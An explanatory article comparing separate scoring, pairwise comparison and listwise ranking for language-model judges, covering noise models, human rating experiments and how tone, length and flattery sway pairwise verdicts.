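# Should an AI judge see candidates together or separately?

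## What an AI judge does and the three ways to show it candidates

An AI judge is a language model that assesses the output of other models. Developers turned to AI judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words a text shares with a reference text, do badly when a good answer can take many forms. Under the broad definition in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a language model receives material to evaluate, together with a context (usually a prompt template), and generates an evaluation, which may be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. This definition allows a judge to read one candidate answer at a time, two, or a whole batch, and it is not obvious which is best.

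### One question, two answers

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which the instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. One candidate is just the number 96, which is correct. The other explains in full sentences how to find the surface area of any cube and gives the formula 6s², but never substitutes 4 for s. Zeng and colleagues mark 96 as the better answer because the instruction was to calculate the area.

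Separate scoring, which the literature usually calls pointwise, takes two calls for this pair, each containing the question and only one of the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a prompt for this, in which the judge is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. One call might return 9 for the number and the other 6 for the formula.

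In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question and both answers, labelled A and B, in a single call. It compares the answers in a few sentences and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie. In their pairwise prompt, Zheng and colleagues also tell the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Their prompt for single answers doesn't include these warnings.

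In listwise judging, the judge sees three or more candidates together. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) show a judge seven answers, labelled A to G, and ask it to list the letters from best to worst. In a second version of the prompt, the judge writes a verdict on each of the 21 possible pairs before giving the list. A listwise judge can also return scores. The model in *RewardAnything* (2025) scores and ranks all the candidates in one call.

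| Format | What one call contains | What it returns | Calls for seven candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | Question and one candidate | A score | 7 |
| Pairwise comparison | Question and two candidates | A preference, or two scores | 21, or 42 with each pair in both orders |
| Listwise judging | Question and all candidates | A ranking, or a list of scores | 1 |

The figure is 42 because many researchers run each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. This offsets position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt.

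### What people use judges for

Training probably uses more verdicts than anything else. A reward model is a judge whose scores serve as the reward when another model learns by trial and error. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which the model being trained produces several answers to the same prompt, called rollouts, and is then updated to make answers that score above the group's average more likely. Training therefore needs a score for each answer. Many reward models learn to produce these scores from human preferences between pairs of answers, using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores.

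Scores are also useful after training, when a system can generate several answers to a user's question and deliver the one the judge rates highest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, treat this kind of search as the second main use of reward models, alongside training.

Leaderboards are a third use, and they exist in both formats. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, score each chat model's 160 replies separately, and they averaged the scores. Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark described in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), uses 500 difficult prompts from real users and has GPT-4 compare each model's answer with a fixed baseline answer.

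The last use is overseeing models stronger than the judge. A judge that can neither produce the right answer nor check it unaided has to rely on information from other models. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, while in debate, two models can contest each other's claims. Joint presentation plays a different role here, because the opposing case may contain the only evidence the judge can understand against a false claim.

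### Scores, preferences and what the judge can see

The words "pointwise" and "pairwise" each tend to describe two decisions at once, whether the judge returns a score or a preference and whether it sees the candidates separately or together. All four combinations are possible.

Wang and colleagues have the judge read both answers in one prompt and rate each from 1 to 9. The output looks like that of separate scoring, but the judge has seen both answers. It also writes the ratings one after the other, so the second depends on the first answer and its rating. The reverse, deriving a preference from separate scores, is just as common. When *JudgeBench* (2024) tests reward models, each model scores the two responses independently and the higher score counts as the preference. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on models that generate images, derives preferences the same way.

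The labels "pointwise" and "pairwise" don't reliably show whether a judge sees candidates together. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, sorts reward models into the two groups by their output. Liu and colleagues likewise call their model, DeepSeek-GRM, pointwise because it gives each answer its own score from 1 to 10, but in their formula the judge receives all n answers at once. Song and colleagues list the same model as pairwise. Both labels are defensible, but whether one candidate can affect another's score depends only on the input. DeepSeek-GRM is therefore a separate scorer when it receives a single answer and a joint one when it receives several.

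The choice of output also matters, though less here. "A is better" can describe two excellent answers or two dreadful ones. Some designs recover part of this lost information. Gu and colleagues describe a scheme with two kinds of tie, one for a pair of good answers and one for a pair of bad ones, and Wang and colleagues try a five-step scale that separates slight from significant preferences. Subtracting one score from another gives a preference, but turning preferences into scores takes many comparisons and a model to combine them.

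### The independence condition

Here x is the prompt, and A and B are two candidate answers. Under separate scoring, the score of A is s(x, A), a function of the prompt and that answer. Under joint presentation, it is s(x, A; B), where the semicolon marks B as what should be background. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar notation. Its separate judge takes the prompt and one response and returns a number from 1 to 7, while its pairwise judge takes the prompt and two responses and returns one of them or a tie.

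A judge's scores are independent if the score for A does not depend on the alternative, so that s(x, A; B) = s(x, A; B′) for every pair of alternatives B and B′. Separate scoring always meets this condition because the judge doesn't see B when it scores A. A joint judge meets it only if it ignores B when it scores A, which the format does not ensure.

Scoring candidates independently has two useful consequences. First, if the preference between A and B is just the sign of s(x, A) − s(x, B), adding a third candidate C cannot reverse it. A joint judge's preference can reverse, and Song and colleagues identify the way scores change with the candidate set as a weakness of listwise judging. Second, preferences cannot run in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because numerical scores always have a consistent order.

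Both claims need a small qualification because language models are random. The same call can return 7 once and 8 the next time. Song and colleagues treat a score as a draw from a distribution that depends only on the prompt and the answer. Independence then applies to the distribution, which a third candidate does not affect. Wang and colleagues point out that circles can still appear if one ranks answers by which would win more often over repeated draws rather than by their average scores. The same thing happens with sets of dice where each die beats the next and the last beats the first.

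Independence only prevents the text of B from affecting the score of A. The score can still be inaccurate, since a judge that reads A alone may set s(x, A) too high because of A's confident tone.

### Wanted and unwanted influence

Whether B should be allowed to affect A's score depends on the kind of influence it has. In the cube example, the weaker model that Zeng and colleagues used originally answered 144, and they changed the number to 96 by hand when they checked the pair. Suppose a judge had to score the original answer of 144, which we can call A. If the judge sees A alone, it has to do the multiplication without being prompted. If it also sees a second candidate, B, that gives 96 and shows that six faces of 16 make 96, it can see both that the answers disagree and how to settle which is right. A's score should then fall. This influence is desirable because B exposes an error in A,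 which brings s(x, A; B) closer than s(x, A) to the score A deserves.

In the pair as it stands in the test set, the correct 96 appears next to the polished paragraph about cubes in general. The number may look thin by comparison and lose points even though it is still correct, which is an unwanted influence. Many such cases involve what Tripathi and colleagues call a distractor feature, a trait that changes an answer without changing how well it meets the stated criterion. They study assertiveness, prolixity (more words, and more complicated ones) and sycophancy (a flattering or overly agreeable tone). If the criterion is whether an answer follows formatting instructions, a confident rewrite that follows them equally well should get the same verdict. When the verdict changes, they call it distracted evaluation.

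Influences on an AI judge do not divide neatly into helpful substance and harmful style. Zheng and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 judged two answers to a simple arithmetic question about the price of some books. The correct total was $280, which GPT-4 could reach when asked the question on its own, and the candidates answered $115 and $295. As a judge, GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295 and declared the second candidate right. It was misled by a number in the answer, not by style. A single wrong answer might have misled it too, but each additional candidate adds text that can either correct or mislead the judge. An influence should therefore be assessed by whether it moves the score toward or away from the answer's real quality.

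### How researchers test judges

Researchers establish which answer is better in two ways. They can ask people which answer they prefer, in which case the judge does well if it agrees. They can also use questions with known correct answers, in which case the judge does well if it prefers the correct response. Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that Song and colleagues use, includes 10,200 pairs with human preferences and 12,700 from tests with checkable answers.

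Labels also come in different forms. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) assembles a collection in which single outputs have a human score or a correctness label, pairs have a preference, and lists have a ranking. A fair comparison of judging formats needs a common form, usually the pairwise preference. Wang and colleagues convert both separate scores and listwise rankings into pairwise verdicts, then give one point for the right winner, half a point for a tie and nothing for the wrong winner.

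MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, represents ordinary answers. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, split evenly among eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models of very different strength answered all the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. Agreement between two types of judge is the probability that a random member of each type gives the same verdict on a random question. The labels are noisy, since two human labellers agreed on 81% of first-turn pairs, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wang and colleagues keep only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which the labellers were unanimous. This makes the labels more trustworthy but probably discards many of the close pairs, where one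 would most expect the formats to differ.

LLMBar, from Zeng and colleagues, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. The 319 pairs of its adversarial part, LLMBar-Adversarial, are there to deceive. The disobedient answer tends to be the more polished one, and the test set contains four kinds:

- In 134 pairs it is a good reply to a similar but different instruction, usually from a stronger model than the one that wrote the obedient answer. The cube pair belongs here.
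- In 92 pairs GPT-4 made up the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT replied to it.
- In 47 pairs GPT-4 wrote an answer that was meant to look right and be unhelpful.
- The remaining 46 pairs Zeng and colleagues constructed by hand.

The labels are much cleaner than MT-Bench's. Two experts agreed 94% of the time on a sample of 80 pairs from all of LLMBar. Zeng and colleagues compare this with 63% for MT-Bench, but that figure counts ties as a verdict, so the 81% above is the fairer comparison.

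The way Zeng and colleagues built the adversarial part of their set may put pairwise comparison at some disadvantage. After generating candidate pairs, they ran four ChatGPT-based pairwise judges on each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. The remaining pairs are therefore ones that pairwise judges of 2023 often got wrong, and no similar filter removed pairs that are easy to judge by separate scoring. It is hard to say how far this disadvantage carries over to stronger judges.

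The two benchmarks emphasize different measures, discrimination and robustness. Discrimination is how well a judge tells apart candidates that differ only slightly in quality. Robustness is how little its verdict changes when something irrelevant to quality changes. RM-Bench, another test for reward models, is designed to measure both by pairing answers with subtle differences in content and writing each in several styles. Robustness can also be measured without labels. Tripathi and colleagues record which of two MT-Bench answers a judge prefers, rewrite the losing answer to include a distractor feature, and count how often the verdict flips. A low count is not enough to show that a judge is good, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never flip but couldn't tell good answers from bad ones.

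## Why comparing can reveal differences that scoring misses

Suppose a judge has to pick the better of two summaries of the same article, and they differ slightly in quality. If it scores them in separate calls, the ranking depends on two scores, each with some error, and the errors can easily be larger than the difference between the summaries. If it reads both in one call, some of the error affects both in the same way and doesn't change which one it picks.

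For example, both summaries may repeat a figure from the article that looks wrong to the judge. If the judge scores them in separate calls, it might take two points off one and let the figure pass in the other. In a single call, it will probably treat both the same way. This matters only for errors that vary between calls, because taking two points off both summaries wouldn't change their order.

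A separate score also depends on how the judge interprets a 7. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so unless the prompt describes each level of the scale, the judge has to choose a standard each time. If it is slightly stricter when scoring the better summary, that summary can get the lower score. A judge comparing the two summaries doesn't need such a standard, because it only has to decide which one is better.

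Finally, the scale may be too coarse. If the summaries deserve 7.3 and 6.8 but the judge can only give whole numbers, both get a 7. A judge that sees them together can still prefer the one that deserves 7.3.

### A worked example

A simple model puts numbers on this. Let answer A be better than answer B by 0.5 points, and let each separate score equal the answer's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The difference between the two scores then averages 0.5. Its error has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The judge ranks A first when the difference is positive, which has probability

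Φ(0.5 / 1.41) ≈ Φ(0.35) ≈ 0.64,

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The judge therefore finds the better answer about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a comparison, the judge assesses the gap directly, with a single error of standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.7, the judge picks the better answer with probability Φ(0.5 / 0.7) ≈ 0.76. Matching that accuracy with separate scores would require averaging about four scores per answer, or eight calls in all, with errors that are independent between calls.

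A value of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 between the judge's errors on the two answers. If the errors are the same size as before and have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ), which at that correlation is about 0.49, the square of 0.7. About three-quarters of the variance in each error would then have to come from things that affect both answers alike when they are judged in the same call.

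| Comparison noise (σ) | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 76% |
| 1.0 | 69% |
| 1.41 | 64%, the same as separate scoring |
| 2.0 | 60% |
| 3.0 | 57% |

Comparing loses its advantage at σ = 1.41, and separate scoring is better above that. σ could exceed 1.41 if a weak judge gets confused by two long answers at once, or if the judge exaggerates contrasts, so that an undeserved point for one answer tends to come with an undeserved deduction for the other. With ρ = −1, σ is 2 and accuracy falls to 60%.

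The model leaves out errors that always favour the same kind of answer. Suppose the judge gives the worse answer 0.8 extra points because of its polished prose, making the apparent gap −0.3. The judge then chooses the better answer 42% of the time from separate scores, but only 33% of the time in a comparison with σ = 0.7. Lower noise makes the verdicts worse here because the judge follows its bias more reliably. Noise alone cannot reduce a judge's accuracy below 50%, so accuracy below chance indicates a bias of this kind.

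Coarse scales are mostly a problem for judges that are otherwise precise. When scores have errors of standard deviation 1, rounding them to whole numbers makes about 26% of pairs tie, but accuracy only falls from 64% to 63% if a tie counts as half a correct verdict. When the errors have standard deviation 0.2, unrounded scores give the right order 96% of the time, but rounding makes about half the pairs tie and lowers accuracy to about 75%.

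### Do people compare more accurately than they score?

The model cannot show whether comparison noise is in fact lower. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on people in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They turned the numbers into preferences by checking which of two consecutive items a worker had rated higher, counting a tie as half an error.

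The figures below come from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), an extended version of the work. The tagline and image relevance tasks have no correct answers, so "error" there means the rate at which workers disagreed with one another.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
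| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of a tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of an image | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster in all seven tasks and had the lower error in six. However, the large gains were in the perceptual tasks of judging circles and piano notes. In the two tasks closest to what AI judges do, finding mistakes in a text and rating taglines, the methods differed by only two points, in opposite directions. The 2014 figures favour comparison more, with a scoring error for city distances of 46% rather than 20% and comparison slightly ahead on taglines.

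Comparisons can be more accurate than scores, even though anyone can turn two scores into a preference. Shah and colleagues conclude that asking people for a comparison sets off a different mental process from scoring, with its own, usually smaller, errors. If people instead compared two items by privately scoring each one and subtracting, their comparisons could not contain more information than those scores. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing data cannot add information about what is being measured.

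Later work supports the claim that the two kinds of data differ. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) tested 2,017 direct comparisons against 1,671 derived from scores, all from six of the experiments. The test measures how much the win rates for each pair differ between the two sets, then shuffles the data between the sets many times to see how often chance alone gives a difference as large. This happened in 0.3% of the shuffles. The same test found no difference between two seasons of results in four European football leagues, so it does not flag every two sets of data as different. The test does not show which set is more accurate.

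These experiments may understate what an AI judge gains from seeing two answers together. The workers who gave scores saw the whole set of items within one task, so they could adjust their scale as they went along. The experiments therefore mainly compare scores with preferences as outputs. A language model that scores one answer per call can't adjust its scale this way, because it doesn't see the other answers.

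### How low does comparison noise have to be?

The threshold of 1.41 applies when the aim is to order a single pair. Shah and colleagues consider the harder aim of recovering the quality of every item from many noisy measurements. Suppose there are d items and n measurements in total. With scores, each item gets n/d measurements, so the average squared error per item is σ_c² × d/n, where σ_c is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. For comparisons, they assume the judge perceives the gap between two items plus normal noise of standard deviation σ, and reports only the sign of that noisy gap. They prove that the best achievable worst-case error is also proportional to d/n. It equals σ² × d/n times a factor that depends on σ and on how far apart the items can be.

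Since d/n appears on both sides, it cancels. Comparing is therefore better whenever its noise is below some threshold, and that threshold doesn't depend on the number of items. This isn't obvious, because a comparison yields only one bit, so one might expect scoring to work better as the data grow.

The proof locates the threshold only very roughly. With the constants in the 2014 version, comparisons are guaranteed to do better only if scores are at least nine times as noisy as comparisons, and scores are guaranteed to do better only if comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy as scores. Nearly all realistic cases lie in between. The practical advice in that version, which is more useful than the bounds, is to collect a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known answers, estimate the noise in each, and then choose.

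Shah and colleagues also tried to estimate the true values in three of the tasks, using the responses of five randomly chosen workers at a time. For distances, where comparing was less noisy, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where the noise was about equal, the errors were nearly the same (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks, including spelling. So for a leaderboard, where the order matters most, comparisons may be worthwhile even when they are no better at estimating the true values.

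### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Shah and colleagues treat the difference between the formats as a difference in noise. Research on how people value products and job candidates suggests more specifically that people give some qualities almost no weight until they have something to compare them with.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the like-new one and $20 for the torn one, but students who saw both offered more for the torn one. The difference between the separate prices was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was clear (p < 0.001).

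Hsee argues that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, while everyone knows that a torn cover is bad, so a student who sees only one dictionary has to judge it mainly by its cover. In another experiment, students set salaries for programmers who differed in their grades and in how many programs they had written in a fictional language called KY. When asked how well they could judge each quality, the students gave an average of 3.7 out of 4 for grades and 2.1 for the number of programs. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 if that candidate had high grades and $26,800 if that candidate had written more programs, according to Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. Students who saw both candidates offered slightly more to the one who had written more programs.

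A reversal does not by itself show which preference is right, but the answer is clearer in an ice cream experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe. One seller puts 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, and another puts 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. People who see only one serving will pay more for the small, overfilled cup, though it contains less ice cream, while people who see both will pay more for the larger serving.

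If the problem is a missing reference point, one can also supply it directly. Hsee did this with CD players, whose sound quality he gave as a percentage of distortion that few students could interpret. Students who saw only one player offered $256 for the one that held more discs and $212 for the one with better sound, while students who saw both preferred the one with better sound. When Hsee added that distortion ranges from 0.002% to 0.012% on the market, the reversal disappeared, and students who saw only one player offered $222 for the better-sounding one and $177 for the other.

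In a related experiment by Hsee and colleagues, 294 students each rated one university applicant from 0 to 10 on the basis of a single score on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing else gave average ratings of 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for a score of 1,400. Those who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best gave 3.0 and 8.3. Knowing the range widened the gap from 0.7 to 5.3 points, even though no student saw a second applicant.

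This suggests that a better prompt could give an AI judge some of what it gains from seeing a second answer. A description of each score level, or an example of a mediocre and an excellent answer, may help with separate scoring in the same way the range helped the students. A second answer will still help when nobody can describe the range in advance, as with the thoroughness of a proof or a literature review.

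### When joint viewing reduces a bias

Bohnet, Van Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, found that comparing candidates can also reduce reliance on a trait unrelated to quality. Students first did two rounds of either a word-search puzzle or a set of sums. Men and women did not differ significantly at either task. Then 554 other students acted as employers. They saw a candidate's gender, first-round score and some filler details, and could either hire the candidate or take someone at random from the pool. Employers earned $1 for each correct answer their worker had given in the second round.

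Each candidate had a first-round score of either 9 or 10, and 10 was average. Some employers saw one candidate, and others saw a man and a woman, one with each score. Employers who saw one candidate relied significantly more on gender stereotypes, while those who saw two relied more on the scores.

Bohnet and colleagues offer two explanations. Comparing candidates may prompt people to reason instead of going by intuition. It also gives them more data, since a woman who did better at sums than the man she is compared with is evidence against the stereotype. This also fits Hsee's account, because a 9 is easier to interpret next to a 10.

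This is good evidence that joint viewing need not increase bias, but the conditions were favourable. The employers had an accurate performance number that was easy to compare, and they had money at stake. An AI judge rarely has such a number. If the most obvious difference between two answers is their style, comparing them may draw the judge's attention to style instead of quality.

### How to read a score from a language model

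When an AI judge scores candidates separately, some differences between them are missed because of how people read the scores. Before a language model writes a score, on a scale of 1 to 9 for example, it assigns a probability to each possible score. People usually keep only the most likely one, but they could instead take the mean by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

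Suppose a judge scoring answer A gives a probability of 0.1 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.4 to 8. For answer B, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The most likely score is 7 for both, so the answers tie. But the mean is 7.3 for A and 6.7 for B, so using only the most likely score loses the judge's preference for A.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs that each have a preferred answer. Their judges were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The mean did better in 92 of 120 cases. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it gave its verdict without first writing an explanation. In the joint formats, it judged each pair in both orders, so every format used two calls per pair.

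| Format | RewardBench, most likely | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, most likely | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call, scored | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Two answers per call, both scored | 87.4% | 87.6% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Two answers per call, one preferred | 89.7% | 90.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Using the mean score instead of the most likely score improves separate scoring by 3 or 4 points and the joint formats by less than one. Ties explain nearly all of this. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. A tie gets half credit, but the means were right on 72% of those pairs. Breaking the ties should add 0.17 × 22, or about 3.7 points, and the actual gain was 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta that tied on 35% of pairs, the same calculation accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 points it gained.

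### How much of the advantage of pairs comes from ties?

Asking GPT-4o which of two answers it prefers beats scoring them separately by 5.7 points on RewardBench and 5.1 on MT-Bench when each answer gets the judge's most likely score. The lead shrinks to 2.5 and 2.7 points when each answer gets the mean of the judge's score distribution instead. So roughly half of the advantage comes from ties on a coarse scale, and taking the mean recovers that half without showing the judge a second answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, scoring both answers together beats scoring them separately by 10.5 points on MT-Bench with the most likely score, but has no lead with the mean.

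The share of the lead that disappears when scores are read as means differs more between the two benchmarks when the judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, as many prompts require. After writing out an argument, a model puts more of its probability on one score, so taking the mean adds less information. With explanations, using means instead of the most likely score cuts GPT-4o's lead from stating a preference over scoring separately from 3.3 to 1.2 points on RewardBench, but only from 4.4 to 3.7 on MT-Bench. This concentration on one score can also reduce accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's separate scores on RewardBench, read as means, were right 79.3% of the time without explanations and 72.7% with them.

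A finer scale doesn't prevent ties on its own. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs, up from 17%, and accuracy fell by about 2 points on both benchmarks. The model probably kept using the same few numbers. When the mean was rounded to the nearest whole number instead, the finer scale reduced ties from 16% to 3%.

Pairwise verdicts can lose information in the same way. If a judge prefers A in one order and B in the other, evaluators usually call it a tie, even when one preference was strong and the other marginal. Wang and colleagues instead averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict. With Llama-3.1-8B choosing between A, B and a tie, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. A fair comparison of scoring and pairwise judging therefore needs a good method for extracting the judge's preferences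 from each.

Ties do not explain all of the difference. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, GPT-4o gets 88.0% with separate scores and 93.6% when it states a preference, both read as means, so seeing the second answer does seem to help here. The smaller models gain less from pairs and often do better with separate scores, which Wang and colleagues attribute to judging two answers at once being more demanding. These models' comparison noise may be above the threshold in the worked example. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may stay below the threshold more easily.

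On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, all four judges did worse when they scored both answers in one call than when they scored them separately. GPT-4o fell from 79.8% to 70.8%, again using means and no explanations, and the three smaller models fell to between 39% and 45%. Noise cannot explain those below-chance results. Something in the worse answers must have consistently raised the judges' scores for them, and it had a stronger effect when the judges also saw the better answer.

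## How comparison gives weight to tone, length and polish

When two answers are equally or almost equally good on the stated criterion, a judge that has to pick one must choose based on some other difference. Often the most visible difference is a confident tone, extra length or neater formatting. That could explain why some judges do worse than chance when a misleading answer appears next to a plain one.

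Suppose answer A is q points better than answer B on the criterion, but B is s points more polished. If the judge gives quality a weight of 1 and polish a weight of w, it picks B whenever w × s is greater than q, or equivalently, whenever w is greater than q/s. The table assumes that s is 2.

| A's lead in quality (q) | Style weight above which B wins |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.0 |
| 1 point | 0.5 |
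| 0.5 points | 0.25 |
| 0.1 points | 0.05 |
| None | Anything above 0 |

A judge with a style weight of 0.3 picks A when A leads by a point or more, and B when the gap is smaller. So a style weight can decide close pairs even when it is too small to change the result in most pairs.

This formula doesn't depend on the format, though. A judge that scores answers separately and adds 0.3 points for each point of polish would put them in the same order. If comparison makes judges more prone to this error, there must be another reason, and there are two main possible explanations.

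Comparison can make style count for more in two ways. The first is distortion, which only does harm. Seeing the answers side by side may draw the judge's attention to their style and so increase w, the weight the judge gives to style. The second is sensitivity, where w stays the same but comparison lets smaller differences affect the verdict. Suppose two answers are equally good and polish earns one of them an extra 0.3 points. A judge scoring them separately in whole numbers may give both a 6, while a pairwise judge picks the polished one. But the pairwise judge would also notice a real lead of 0.3 points in quality that whole-number scores would hide, so sensitivity can help as well as harm.

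Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that comparison can distort a judge's decision by giving too much weight to qualities such as fluency. They compare the judge to an interviewer who is hiring a research engineer and prefers the more fluent speaker, even though the other candidate may have stronger technical skills. They also cite older psychological studies in which people simplified complex choices by using only part of the information. Hsee's dictionary experiment suggests the opposite, because students gave the torn cover less weight when they saw both dictionaries. A confident tone, like a torn cover, is easy to judge alone, so by this reasoning comparison should help a judge look past it. These studies tested people, so they don't settle how an AI judge will behave.

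### Equal answers in different styles

Tripathi and colleagues ran the most direct test. They started with 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules. One prompt asks for a summary of how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with bullet points in one of them and three required keywords. A simple program can check whether an answer follows such rules. GPT-4 wrote answers that followed all three rules, then rewrote each answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any of them.

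The judges were four open models, a small and a large one from each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. They were told to assess only how well an answer followed the formatting rules and to disregard length. Since both versions of an answer follow the rules equally well, the right verdict is a tie.

| Judge | Ties in pairs | Ties with separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% | 84.6% |
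| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.3% | 88.0% |

When shown pairs, the judges almost always picked a winner, and they tended to pick the rewritten version. The larger models responded most to assertiveness, while the smaller ones often favoured wordiness. Larger models weren't always more resistant, since Llama-3.3-70B was more susceptible to flattery than the smaller Llama.

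The difference in ties probably overstates the harm of seeing both answers. Tripathi and colleagues say that each separate score is an average of the possible scores from 1 to 7, weighted by their probabilities. Two such averages would rarely be exactly equal, so they presumably rounded the scores before counting ties, but they don't explain how. An answer that follows every rule should also score near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to add points for style.

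The pairwise judges also had to return a different kind of verdict. They could declare a tie only by choosing a third option, C, which models may be reluctant to do even when they think the answers are equally good. A judge that read both answers and scored each one might have given both a 7. The experiment changed both what the judge saw and what it returned, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

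### Rewriting the loser

Tripathi and colleagues' MT-Bench test covers more ordinary answers. In it, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions to leave facts, figures and even errors unchanged. The table shows how often the verdict then flipped to the rewritten answer, with separate scoring first and pairwise comparison second.

| Judge | Assertive | Wordy | Flattering |
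|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.5% / 33.3% | 8.0% / 31.0% | 10.5% / 34.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.0% / 42.5% | 12.0% / 39.0% | 7.5% / 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.0% / 41.0% | 9.0% / 35.5% | 10.5% / 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5% / 25.5% | 8.0% / 35.2% | 10.2% / 36.0% |

On average, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% of separate scores. The difference was large for every judge and every style, and the 70-billion-parameter models did about as badly at pairwise comparison as the 3-billion-parameter ones.

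Some of these flips may be reasonable, because a clearer and more authoritative version of the same content can be a better answer to an open-ended question. The prompt for assertive rewrites asked for answers that show deep expertise, and many of the originals came from weak models such as LLaMA-13B. This objection doesn't apply to the formatting test, where the criterion was narrow and a program could check it.

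A flip rate is also not an accuracy. Suppose a pairwise judge is right about 80% of pairs before any rewriting and a separate scorer about 75%, a gap like the one GPT-4o showed on MT-Bench when each answer got its most likely score. If flips are spread evenly over right and wrong verdicts, rewriting every losing answer changes their accuracy to

0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 59% for pairs, and

0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.09 ≈ 70% for separate scores.

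The second term in each sum counts the wrong verdicts that become right when flipped. With these numbers, comparison goes from five points ahead to more than ten behind. But this assumes that the extra style always goes to the answer the judge liked less. If it sometimes goes to the preferred answer, where it changes nothing, the two formats are equally accurate when the less-liked answer gets it in about 30% of pairs. Whether comparison is worth its risks therefore depends partly on who writes the answers and whether they have a reason to polish the bad ones.

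### Do separate scores resist everything?

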